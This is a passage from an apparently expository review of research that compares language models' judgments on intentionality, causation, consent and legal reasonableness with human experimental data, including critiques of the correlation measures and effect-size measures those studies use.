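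Most people chose the expected answer in each version, though between 10 and 40 per cent chose something else. To compare people's answers with the models', Almeida and colleagues coded forbidden as 0, permissible as 1 and obligatory as 2, then averaged the answers in each of the nine cells. GPT-4's averages correlated with people's at 0.96 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.82 to 0.99) and Gemini Pro's at 0.82 (0.34 to 0.96). Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 rarely or never gave usable answers.

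A correlation of 0.96 is easier to reach here than it sounds, because Engelmann wrote the stories to range from clearly forbidden to clearly obligatory, and any respondent who recognizes that order will score well.

GPT-4 gave the majority human answer in every run in six of the nine cells, which included all the forbidden and permissible versions, much as it had with the chairman. Its standard deviation averaged 0.16, compared with 0.30 for Gemini Pro and 0.53 for people.

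In the three obligatory versions, GPT-4 instead weakened a human tendency, choosing "obligatory" less often than people did. Almeida and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have steered the model away from endorsing deception, but they had no data to test this. Gemini Pro was also less likely to call a lie obligatory, even where people did, but it was more likely than people to permit some lies that they clearly rejected. Language models in general may be less likely than people to call a lie obligatory, though two models are few to judge by. GPT-4 did not share Gemini Pro's leniency.

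### Newer models and the effect of post-training

Later models still show the Knobe effect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran 12 classic experiments, including both of Knobe's, on ten models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Its main score estimates the probability that the human and model data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. In a check with four of the models, this score averaged 0.97 on Knobe's experiments.

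Rewording the stories lowered the score only to 0.92, and replacing names and places with generic descriptions had about the same effect. Liu and colleagues also asked models to identify the source of the stories. DeepSeek V3.2 named it in every run and GPT OSS 120b in only 5 per cent of runs, yet both scored above 0.99. This counts against the idea that a model has to recognise the experiment to reproduce its result. It doesn't rule out memory, because the reworded stories keep the same structure and a model may have learned the pattern without being able to name Knobe. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a model that says "yes" to every harm and "no" to every help would do very well on it.

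Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the size of this effect directly and looked for its origin. They gave models 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how intentional each side effect was. The size of the effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the part of post-training that further adjusts its weights.

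| Respondent | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |
| People | – | 3.15 |

These differences are measured in points, so a small spread can't inflate them. Every fine-tuned model showed a gap in the same direction as humans, but it was about half the human gap in the Llama and Mistral models and nearly twice the human gap in the largest Gemma. The human figure is rough because it comes from 22 people who read 20 of the scenarios. On this evidence, the fine-tuned models share the direction of the human effect, but only some exaggerate its size.

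Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out an asymmetry that was latent in the original training text. Alternatively, the earlier versions, which were trained only to continue text, may have been poor at answering a question with a number. Their ratings for both kinds of scenario were between about 3.5 and 5.6, as one might expect if the story had little effect on their answers.

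The researchers also replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activity at one layer with the activity from its earlier version, then let the rest of the network run as usual. At the best layer, this cut the gap to 0.03 or less in the three models they tried, and scores on general ability tests fell by only about 1 per cent on average. They conclude that the effect is located in a few layers. But the activity at a layer depends on all the layers before it, so the swap removes the effects of fine-tuning on every layer up to that one. The result therefore also fits an effect that builds up over many layers.

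### Many runs and many people

Raimondi and colleagues generated 283 outputs per model to match a human sample of 283, but they acknowledge that repeated runs of one model are not independent people. Another run is arguably closer to the same person answering again with no memory of the first time. Someone who thinks the chairman harmed the environment intentionally would probably say so again tomorrow.

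Human responses also vary somewhat by group. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the gap between harm and help was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other respondents. These analyses were exploratory, and personal characteristics explained little of the variation overall. Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more random without creating groups of respondents who see the case differently. This is a reason to report the gap in points and the spread separately, and to avoid comparing a model's *d* with a human one. A natural way to measure how much models disagree is to sample different models. In the chairman study, most of the disagreement about praise was between models, with Claude 2.1 giving the same low rating every time and GPT-4 giving a higher one.

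The uniformity matters more when a model stands in for a population, either as simulated participants or as an adviser to millions of users. Nunes and colleagues tried to restore human-like variation by choosing each model's temperature to match the human spread, but this only partly worked. Park and colleagues instead told GPT-3.5 to answer a trolley problem as people of randomly chosen age, race, religion and education. In all 982 runs, the answer was still that it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. In Many Labs 2, 83 per cent of people gave that answer.

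Liu and colleagues had slightly more success with newer models. Giving each simulated participant an age, gender and education raised agreement with human conclusions in nine of ten models, though the average gain was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a detailed life story brought no further improvement on average. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, tested in one model, had no consistent benefit. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model lowered agreement to 0.33, compared with 0.40 for single models. Mixing models produces more varied answers, but the added variation can obscure the difference between conditions that the experiment is meant to detect.

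Hullman and colleagues describe a more modest proposal, which is to accept that models overestimate effects and use them only to rank effects by size. This would work if models exaggerated all effects by a similar factor, but results from HumanStudy-Bench suggest that they don't. Across its findings, the correlation between human and model effect sizes never exceeded 0.31 for any model or prompt, because models reproduced some human effects closely and missed others almost completely.

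## Causation and broken norms: testing whether a human explanation transfers

To apply a human explanation to language models, researchers need to show that it predicts the models' judgments too. The chairman story is a weak test because the rival explanations all predict that people will call the harm intentional. Almeida and colleagues give the example of research on causation, where the explanations make different predictions. One predicts that breaking a rule makes someone seem more of a cause in some situations and less in others.

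### Rule-breakers as causes

A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They say this less often when professors may take pens too, although the professor does the same thing in both versions.

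The effect doesn't just come from the professor's behaviour being unusual. In a version by Roxborough and Cumby (2009), professors always took pens despite the rule and assistants never did despite having permission. Participants still tended to name the professor rather than the assistant as the cause.

People may call the professor the cause as a way of assigning blame. They may take the question to be about responsibility. Or ideas about what should happen may be part of how people think about causes. All three explanations predict the result with the pens.

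Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested a case in which the predictions differ. In their main example, a boss tells Suzy to be at work at exactly 9 a.m. and tells Billy not to come in that morning. Both arrive at 9, and a motion detector goes off. In one version, the detector reacts only to more than one person, so both arrivals are needed. In another, it reacts to anyone, so either is enough. In the control versions, Billy breaks no rule by coming in.

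Three further stories, about a bridge, a computer network and a car battery, brought the total to 16 conditions. Each participant read one story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The researchers recruited 480 people and analysed the answers of the 426 who passed two comprehension questions.

| Version | Billy follows the rules | Billy breaks a rule | Difference |
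|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions needed | 3.37 | 5.61 | +2.24 |
| Either action enough | 4.18 | 3.25 | −0.93 |

Breaking a rule raised Billy's causal rating when both actions were needed and lowered it when either one was enough. Blame doesn't easily explain the decrease, because Billy is equally disobedient in both versions, so a wish to blame him should raise both ratings.

A second experiment, with 370 participants in the analysis, used unlikely events instead of forbidden ones. The average rating rose from 4.58 to 5.58 when both events were needed and fell from 4.67 to 3.89 when either was enough. Blame may still play some part, because the increase in the first experiment was smaller in the battery story, where the outcome was good. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result.

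### The counterfactual-sampling account

Icard and colleagues propose that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently. People are more likely to imagine events that are probable or proper, so if Billy was supposed to stay away, they more readily imagine him staying away. The proposed process has four steps:

1. Imagine a version of the morning in which Billy either comes in or stays away.
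2. If he stays away, keep Suzy in the room and check whether the detector stays silent. This tests whether Billy was necessary.
3. If he comes in, imagine afresh whether Suzy does too, and check whether the detector goes off. This tests whether Billy was sufficient.
4. Repeat, and take the share of checks that succeed as the strength of Billy as a cause.

Let *P*(*B*) be the probability of imagining that Billy comes in, and *P*(*S*) the same for Suzy. Over many repetitions, the result approaches

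strength = [1 − *P*(*B*)] × necessity + *P*(*B*) × sufficiency.

When both arrivals are needed, the detector never goes off without Billy, so necessity is 1. If Billy comes, it goes off only if Suzy does too, so sufficiency is *P*(*S*). The strength is therefore 1 − *P*(*B*) + *P*(*B*)*P*(*S*). When either arrival is enough, Suzy sets off the detector without Billy, so necessity is 0. Billy can also set it off alone, so sufficiency is 1 and the strength is *P*(*B*).

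Suppose that *P*(*S*) is 0.5, and that the boss's order lowers *P*(*B*) from 0.5 to 0.1:

| Version | *P*(*B*) = 0.5 | *P*(*B*) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrivals needed | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
| Either arrival enough | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The order makes people think more about Billy's absence. This makes him a stronger cause when the detector would have stayed silent without him, and a weaker one when it would have gone off anyway.

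These numbers reproduce the directions of the human effects but not the levels. With them, a permitted Billy is a stronger cause when both arrivals are needed (0.75 against 0.5), but people rated him lower there (3.37 against 4.18). If *P*(*B*) starts at 0.9 instead, his strengths are 0.55 and 0.9, and all four values fall in the same order as the human averages. But suitable numbers are easy to find after seeing the data, and the experiment tested only the directions.

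The formula also predicts how Suzy's conduct affects judgments of Billy. With *P*(*B*) at 0.5, lowering *P*(*S*) from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts Billy's causal strength from 0.75 to 0.55 when both are needed, and leaves it at 0.5 when either is enough. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in people. Simpler measures do worse. One subtracts the probability of the alarm without Billy from its probability with him. The difference is *P*(*S*) when both are needed and 1 − *P*(*S*) when either is enough, so this measure predicts that Billy's own rule-breaking makes no difference.

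Another consequence is that, when both events are needed, breaking a rule should matter more if the other person is breaking one too. Lowering *P*(*B*) from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to Billy's causal strength if *P*(*S*) is 0.5, but 0.36 if *P*(*S*) is 0.1. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) later found this interaction in a 1,000-person study of moral rules and a 3,000-person study of how organs and machine parts should work.

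None of these experiments observed people sampling alternatives. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the formula could still hold if *P*(*B*) and *P*(*S*) just measured how normal each event seems. The account would apply to a language model only if the model's ratings rose and fell as the formula predicts, whether or not the model does anything like imagining.

### Results from four early models

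Almeida and colleagues gave the 16 versions to their four models, with the usual 100 runs each. When both actions were needed, all four models rated Billy as more of a cause if he broke a rule, although the confidence interval for Claude 2.1 included zero. When either action was enough, they disagreed:

| Respondent | Effect of rule-breaking when either action is enough (*d*) | 95 per cent interval | Correlation with human averages, all 16 conditions |
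|---|---|---|---|
| People | about −0.5 | – | – |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −1.44 to 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 | −0.33 | −0.91 to 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.08 to 1.35 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 1.20 | 0.58 to 1.82 | 0.68 |

The signs of the effects matter more than their sizes, because the models' low variation inflates *d*. The effects for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 were in the human direction, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Each model gave only about 25 ratings for each combination of causal structure and rule-breaking, and a sample that small would miss a true effect of −0.5 more than half the time. There is stronger evidence that causal structure influenced these two models' ratings, because the effect of rule-breaking differed significantly between the two structures.

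GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated Billy as more of a cause when he broke a rule, even when Suzy would have set off the detector anyway. The counterfactual-sampling account predicts a lower rating in that case, so it doesn't transfer to these two models.

Causal structure had some effect on GPT-4's ratings, since rule-breaking raised them more when both actions were needed. But when nobody broke a rule, GPT-4 gave a rating of 4 every time, whichever structure the story had. When Billy was allowed to act, people rated him higher if his action was enough by itself.

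Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro may moralise causation more than people do, may be less sensitive to causal structure, or may reason differently about the two structures. The blame explanation fits these two models' results better than the human results, which it does not explain well. One could test it with the stories from Icard and colleagues' second experiment, where the abnormal event is unlikely but nobody does anything wrong. If GPT-4 still gave the abnormal event a higher rating when either event was enough to cause the outcome, blame could not be the reason.

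Nobody appears to have published the same test on current models, so the results are most useful for showing that a model can match people closely on one measure and fail on another.

### How the best-correlated model failed the test

GPT-4 had by far the highest correlation with human averages, and was the only one of the four whose correlation was statistically significant. It also departed furthest from people on the comparison designed to test the explanation. Two invented models show how this can happen:

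| Respondent | Both needed, rule followed | Both needed, rule broken | Either enough, rule followed | Either enough, rule broken | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 | – |
| Model C | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Model D | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | −0.12 |

Model C raises its rating for a rule-breaker in both structures, so it misses the crucial decrease when either action is enough. Its correlation is still high because the largest difference in the human data is the high rating for a rule-breaker whose action was needed, which Model C reproduces. Model D gets both directions right, but its ratings are generally too high when either action is enough, which makes its correlation low.

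In the real experiment, the correlation also depended on the four stories. A model's correlation could fall because it rated the bridge story higher than the battery story when people did the reverse, even though that difference has nothing to do with how imagined alternatives affect judgments of cause. The correlation reflects all differences between conditions, with larger ones counting more, but the explanation depends on only one, which is fairly small in people.

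### Larger collections of causal stories

Psychologists have written many causal stories besides the motion detector. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 of them from 20 papers, along with 62 moral dilemmas from four more, and gathered 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each. They classed each causal story as yes, no or ambiguous, based on how people's answers split. The three classes were almost equal in size, so random guessing would match people about a third of the time. GPT-4, the best model tested, matched them 43 per cent of the time.

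Misreading the stories doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's disagreements with people. Nie and colleagues examined its explanations for ten causal stories on which it differed from people, and the explanations had the facts right in all ten. A much smaller model, text-curie-001, misstated the story in eight out of ten.

To find out what the models responded to, Nie and colleagues labelled each story with features such as whether the event was abnormal. They then compared the average rate of "yes" answers in stories with and without each feature. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 had a stronger tendency than people to do this, and the smallest models had none.

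Models from the same company also differed. People are more likely to pick out a cause that breaks a rule than one that is merely unusual. GPT-4 and text-davinci-002 shared this tendency, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed the opposite. A change in training can therefore reverse this tendency.

However, these averages can't test the counterfactual-sampling account. They combine stories in which both events were needed with stories in which either was enough, so an increase in some stories can cancel a decrease in others. A model could match the human average for abnormality while getting the effect of causal structure wrong, as GPT-4 did with the motion detector.

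Researchers can also give a human theory to the model as instructions. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built a set of 1,093 causal questions, most of them rewritten by GPT-4o from stories with known majority answers. They had models identify the events, decide whether each was necessary or sufficient, note intentions and any broken norms, and then follow a fixed procedure to a verdict. Agreement with the expected answers rose from 64 to 72 per cent for GPT-4 and from 57 to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Telling models only to think step by step gave no consistent benefit.

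The models' unaided scores look less poor beside those of four people who tried 100 of the questions and averaged 66 per cent, since many of the original stories divide opinion. The improvement is also weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, because a model that follows the procedure well is bound to score well. Zhang and colleagues had checked that the procedure gave the expected answer to every generated question when its events were labelled correctly. The results show that models can apply a theory of human judgment when someone writes it down for them, but not that they use it otherwise.

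### Inferring causes when no rule is broken

The counterfactual-sampling account combines a picture of what causes what with a tendency to dwell on normal events. Researchers can test the causal picture separately with stories that involve no wrongdoing. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro with 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment.

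Each story described two independent causes of one effect. For example, high urbanisation and low interest in religion might each produce high social mobility. Respondents learned the state of some of these variables and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely another was. Across 11 such questions, the answers can reveal two patterns:

- **Independence:** If mobility is unknown, learning that urbanisation is high should not change the estimate for religion.
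- **Explaining away:** If mobility is known to be high, learning that urbanisation is high should lower the estimate that interest in religion is low, because urbanisation already accounts for the mobility.

People treated one cause as a sign of the other, even though the causes were independent, and they explained away only weakly. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro violated independence more than people did and did not explain away at all. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than people did. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent, while GPT-4o treated one cause as slight evidence against the other. Correlations with human answers ranged from 0.37 for Gemini Pro to 0.63 for Claude.

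Dettki and colleagues also fitted a causal Bayes net to each respondent's answers. The net is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, and they chose the probabilities that best reproduced the answers. When the two causes were allowed to differ in strength, the nets' predictions correlated with the answers at 0.89 for Claude, 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for people. Claude's and GPT-4o's answers thus fit a single causal picture more closely than people's did.

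The researchers then tested a theory that people make errors because they take only a few mental samples, starting from situations where everything is present or everything is absent. Adding this sampling process to the causal network improved the fit for people and, with different settings, for three of the four models. The improvement was substantial for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro but negligible for Claude.

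More recent models seem to make fewer of the human errors. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave the same 11 questions to more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with the same 48 people. Most of the models treated the causes as independent and explained away more strongly than people did, although a minority shared the human bias towards treating the causes as linked.

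This study used a different formula for the Bayes net, called a noisy-OR. If the two causes are equally strong, the probability of the effect when *n* of them are present is

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*)^*n*,

where *m* is the chance that a cause produces the effect and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned does. Suppose that each cause is present half the time. The table works out how likely one cause is, given that the effect has occurred, for two settings:

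| What is known about the other cause | Strong causes (*m* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1) | Weaker causes, more background (*m* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent | 89% | 68% |
| It is present | 54% | 56% |
| Explaining away (the drop) | 35 points | 12 points |

The human drop was about 10 points. As the second setting shows, someone who thinks the stated causes are fairly weak, and that other things could produce the effect, should explain away only a little. The fitted values suggest that people thought this way, giving less weight to the stated causes and more to unmentioned ones than most models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed the effect almost entirely to the stated causes.

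Part of the human "bias" may therefore be a reasonable response to incomplete prompts, which, as Dettki and colleagues acknowledge, didn't say whether to consider other causes. But this can't explain why people treated the two causes as dependent, since they are independent in the fitted net whatever values *m* and *b* take.

The researchers also replaced the variable names with random strings, added irrelevant text, and asked the models to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed under any combination of these. Irrelevant text made many other models explain away less and break independence more often, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored their explaining away. The comparison with people covers only the original wording, because human participants never saw the altered versions.

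Models do less well when they have to work out for themselves whether one thing causes another. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes a test with health-related scenarios in which the outcome was equally likely with and without the supposed cause, so the correct answer was that the two were unrelated. The researchers expected models to be highly accurate, but answers varied widely between models. Dettki and colleagues, by contrast, told models which variables caused which, so the models only had to reason from those relationships.

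## Consent and reasonableness: a clear mismatch and later tests

Consent can make the difference between surgery and assault, or between sex and rape. Almeida and colleagues repeated eight experiments on models, and the one about consent produced the clearest disagreement with people. Unlike people, every model with usable results rated consent as less valid when the person hadn't thought it over.

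### People accept unreflective consent

Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Roseanna Sommers (2022), who ran the original experiment, started from what they call the received view in philosophy, law and medical ethics, that consent is valid only if it is autonomous. This could mean that the person must make the particular decision autonomously, by thinking it through and choosing what suits their own preferences, or only that they must be capable of doing so. A capable adult who says yes without thinking meets the second requirement but not the first.

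Each participant read one of nine scenarios, in which someone consented to a medical procedure, to sex or to the police coming in. This person either thought carefully about the implications, was intelligent and able to do so but didn't bother, or was incapable of such reflection. The measure of valid consent was the average of three questions on a seven-point scale.

Ratings of consent averaged 5.98 when the person reflected, 6.38 when they could have reflected but didn't, and 4.78 when they were incapable of reflection. The ability to reflect therefore mattered to people, but they didn't give lower ratings when someone failed to use it. The slight preference for unreflective consent (p = .019) is odd, because neither reading of the received view predicts it.

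### Three early models disagreed

Almeida and colleagues requested 200 responses from each of their four models. They dropped Claude 2.1, which gave no valid answers about sexual consent, and kept 199 responses from GPT-4, 145 from Llama 2 and 122 from Gemini Pro.

In the text, they nevertheless attribute to Claude 2.1 several results that almost certainly belong to Gemini Pro. The correlation table lists Gemini Pro and omits Claude, and the overall average of 4.20 reported for Claude is very close to the mean of Gemini Pro's averages in the three settings.

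All three remaining models rated unreflective consent by a capable person as significantly less valid than reflective consent. GPT-4 still rated this unreflective consent as more valid than consent from someone incapable of reflection, while Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not rate these two kinds of consent significantly differently.

The models also disagreed with people, and with one another, about how valid consent was overall and in each setting:

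| Respondent | Sex | Medical | Police | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.90 | 5.80 | 5.23 | 5.70 |
| GPT-4 | 6.12 | 6.05 | 6.47 | 6.18 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.44 | 4.58 | 4.66 | 4.20 |
| Llama 2 | 2.68 | 2.03 | 1.85 | 2.22 |

People rated consent to the police lowest, while GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated it highest. Llama 2 ranked the settings in the same order as people did, but its ratings were more than three points lower.

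### How firm the mismatch is

None of the three models' averages correlated significantly with people's. GPT-4's correlation was 0.58, an imprecise estimate, and the others were 0.39 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for Gemini Pro. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because with only nine conditions a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. Each of Gemini Pro's averages also came from only about 14 responses, so noise could have hidden a moderate correlation.

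Another problem is that the models' answers to the three consent questions didn't fit together well. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha. For three questions whose answers vary equally,

α = 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between the questions. Alpha was 0.74 for people, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.49. It was 0.63 for GPT-4 (*r* about 0.36), 0.53 for Gemini Pro (0.27) and 0.23 for Llama 2 (0.09). When questions are this loosely related, their average may not measure a single judgment about consent.

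The cause seems to differ between models. Without the first question, GPT-4's alpha would rise to 0.76, about the human level, so GPT-4 may have understood that question differently. Llama 2's alpha would exceed 0.9 without the third question. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the correct-answer effect is partly responsible in Llama 2, since answers that hardly vary are unlikely to correlate.

The human result is also uncertain. When Almeida and colleagues reanalysed the data, people's tendency to rate unreflective consent higher narrowly missed significance (p = .052), which is too weak to conclude that people think carelessness makes consent more valid. The models still disagree with people, because all three rated unreflective consent lower and people gave no sign of doing so. This comparison is better evidence of a mismatch than the correlations are, although it comes from one set of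 stories and three early models.

### Doctrine as a possible explanation

The models' answers look more like the received view than people's do, at least on its stricter reading. On that reading, reflective consent is valid, and the other two kinds both fail because neither involves an autonomous decision. Gemini Pro came close to this pattern. Its ratings of reflective consent did not differ significantly from people's, but it rated the other two kinds lower than people did. It may have learned the doctrine from legal and ethical writing, as the Expert AI view suggests.

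The other two models fit the doctrine badly. GPT-4's ratings were well above the midpoint even when the person was incapable of reflection, although such consent is invalid under the received view. Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given too much weight to the person saying yes. Llama 2, by contrast, rated even careful consent by a capable adult as invalid. Post-training could have made it less likely to endorse consent on sensitive topics, which would lower its ratings even if it had learned nothing about the doctrine.

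Following doctrine is therefore a reasonable explanation for one model and at best a partial one for the others.

### Newer models on negligence and deception

One way to test whether models follow legal doctrine is to use cases where ordinary people contradict the textbooks and check which of the two the models' answers match. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel does this in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, with about 10,000 simulated responses from models including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In the main version, Arbel told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner who leans Democrat. Arbel calls a model aligned with people if its judgments shift in the same direction as theirs when the story changes.

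The first experiment was about negligence. Under the Hand formula, a well-known economic test, skipping a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a $100 repair would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $20,000 injury, the expected harm is $200, so the owner should make the repair. Courts also consider what most people do, but don't treat it as decisive.

Christopher Jaeger gave 99 people accident stories that varied the cost of a precaution and how common it was. On a 21-point scale, they rated skipping the precaution 4.98 points more negligent when 90 per cent of people took it than when 10 per cent did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave more weight to common practice than to cost. Both effects were larger in the models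 than in people, at 9.71 points for common practice and 4.41 for whether the precaution was worth its cost.

Arbel gives two possible explanations for why cost affected the models' answers more than people's. The models may have learned this from legal texts, or people may also be influenced by cost and Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect it. The second explanation can't fully account for the average across models, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human effect reaches only 2.56. The first has some support, because the effect of cost was 6.75 points when the models answered without playing a character, which put their default answers closer to the economic test. However, playing a character made the models less like people in another respect, by increasing their already exaggerated response to common practice.

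The second experiment, based on earlier work by Sommers, was about consent obtained by a lie. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk says a camera is a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the item correctly but lies about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet also that the customer had consented more in that case. Legal doctrine would suggest the opposite, that a lie undermines consent more if it matters more to the victim.

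| Average rating (1 to 7) | Lie about the item | Lie about the points | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the lie: people | 5.46 | 6.31 | +0.85 |
| Importance of the lie: models | 5.00 | 6.41 | +1.40 |
| Consent: people | 3.68 | 4.72 | +1.04 |
| Consent: models | 2.08 | 2.42 | +0.35 |

The models as a group reproduced both differences, and for each difference seven of the eight matched the human direction. If each model had a 50 per cent chance of matching, at least seven would match only 3.5 per cent of the time. But that calculation assumes the models are independent, and models trained on similar text are likely to match or fail together.

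This is still better evidence than a single matching effect, because a model that simply judged that worse lies leave less consent would get one of the two differences wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that newer models now share the human view of unreflective consent, since the customer's mistake comes from being deceived, not from failing to think.

### What agreement in direction leaves out

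By Arbel's definition, the models are aligned with people in the reward-points story. Yet people's average rating of consent after the lie about the points was above the midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards saying the customer had consented. The models' average was 2.42, which fairly clearly indicates no consent. A judge who asked these models whether the public would see consent here would get the wrong answer, even though the models passed Arbel's test.

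The definition also leaves out how much each factor matters relative to the others. In the negligence experiment, common practice affected people's judgments about 4.5 times as much as cost did, and the models' about 2.2 times as much. The human ratio is very uncertain because the effect of cost was small. Even so, models and people could disagree about a case where a precaution is unusual but cheap, even though each factor moves their judgments in the same direction.

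Arbel accepts much of this, concluding that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. The definition also has an advantage, because nobody knows whether a model's rating of 6 means the same as a person's. Direction is a reasonable first test of whether human explanations carry over to models, and the early models failed it on unreflective consent. Passing it would still not show that models and people judge for the same reasons.

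Arbel's third experiment directly compared the models' ratings with people's. In the scenario, a consumer hears, and reads in a flyer, that there is no fee, but the small print allows a $2.99 charge each time the payment goes through. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had asked laypeople and people with legal training how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. All eight models rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest, but so did both groups of people, so this result can't show which group the models resemble.

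Arbel calculated how far each model's three average ratings were from those of laypeople and of legally trained respondents. Five models were closer to laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained respondents. A five-to-three split could arise by chance (p = .36). The models also rated the fee as less fair than laypeople did. These results therefore only weakly support Arbel's conclusion that the models sound like ordinary consumers, and they don't show how the models would compare with professional judges.

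### Reasonable amounts

Many legal rules require people to act reasonably without specifying an amount. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked each of 26 models 25 questions about these amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and repeated each question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom estimated the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal amount.

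Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well, and report that no average or median was wildly different. Some of their medians are hard to square with that:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |
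| Minutes for a typical police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15 | 5 |

For 23 of the 25 questions, the distribution of the models' answers differed from people's by a statistically significant amount. That count overstates the disagreement, because with hundreds of answers per question even small differences are statistically significant. A more informative measure is the largest gap, at any given number, between the share of people's answers and the share of model answers at or below that number. The gap reached 50 percentage points for only four questions, including those on immigrant detention and lawyers' fees.

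The models often agreed with one another where people did not. They nearly always gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, and most said that a city could reasonably charge $50 for a permit to demonstrate. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard, which calls for judgment, as if it were a fixed rule. The pattern resembles the correct-answer effect, but the uniformity extends across models from six developers. However, the models disagreed more than people did about how long the government could detain an immigrant.

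The models could have learned some of these answers from their training text, although Patel and colleagues doubt this. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. Both figures match the models' typical answers. If the models were drawing on such rules, their answers differed from people's because the models had learned more law, as may also have happened with Gemini Pro on consent. Questions about an invented country with no such statutes would help separate legal knowledge from a judgment about what is reasonable.

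This also bears on their finding that the models favour governments and corporations. Most of the figures in the table fit that finding, but the 90-day answer may only reflect the statute. Other answers point the opposite way, as the models tended to let a city charge less for a demonstration permit than people did and to tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company. Patel and colleagues treat the pattern as preliminary.

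They also found that the models' answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. These differences were tiny, less than 0.02 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Among the people surveyed, demographic groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions.

### Simulated jurors

Lawyers already use companies that offer simulated juries, and a model used this way needs to match the level of human judgments as well as their direction. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested this with about 1,200 people eligible for jury service in the United States. Each participant read about a robbery trial in which another defendant had confessed, and rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession increased the likelihood that the accused was guilty. The four versions of the confession ranged from naming the accused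 to more indirect references such as "the other person".

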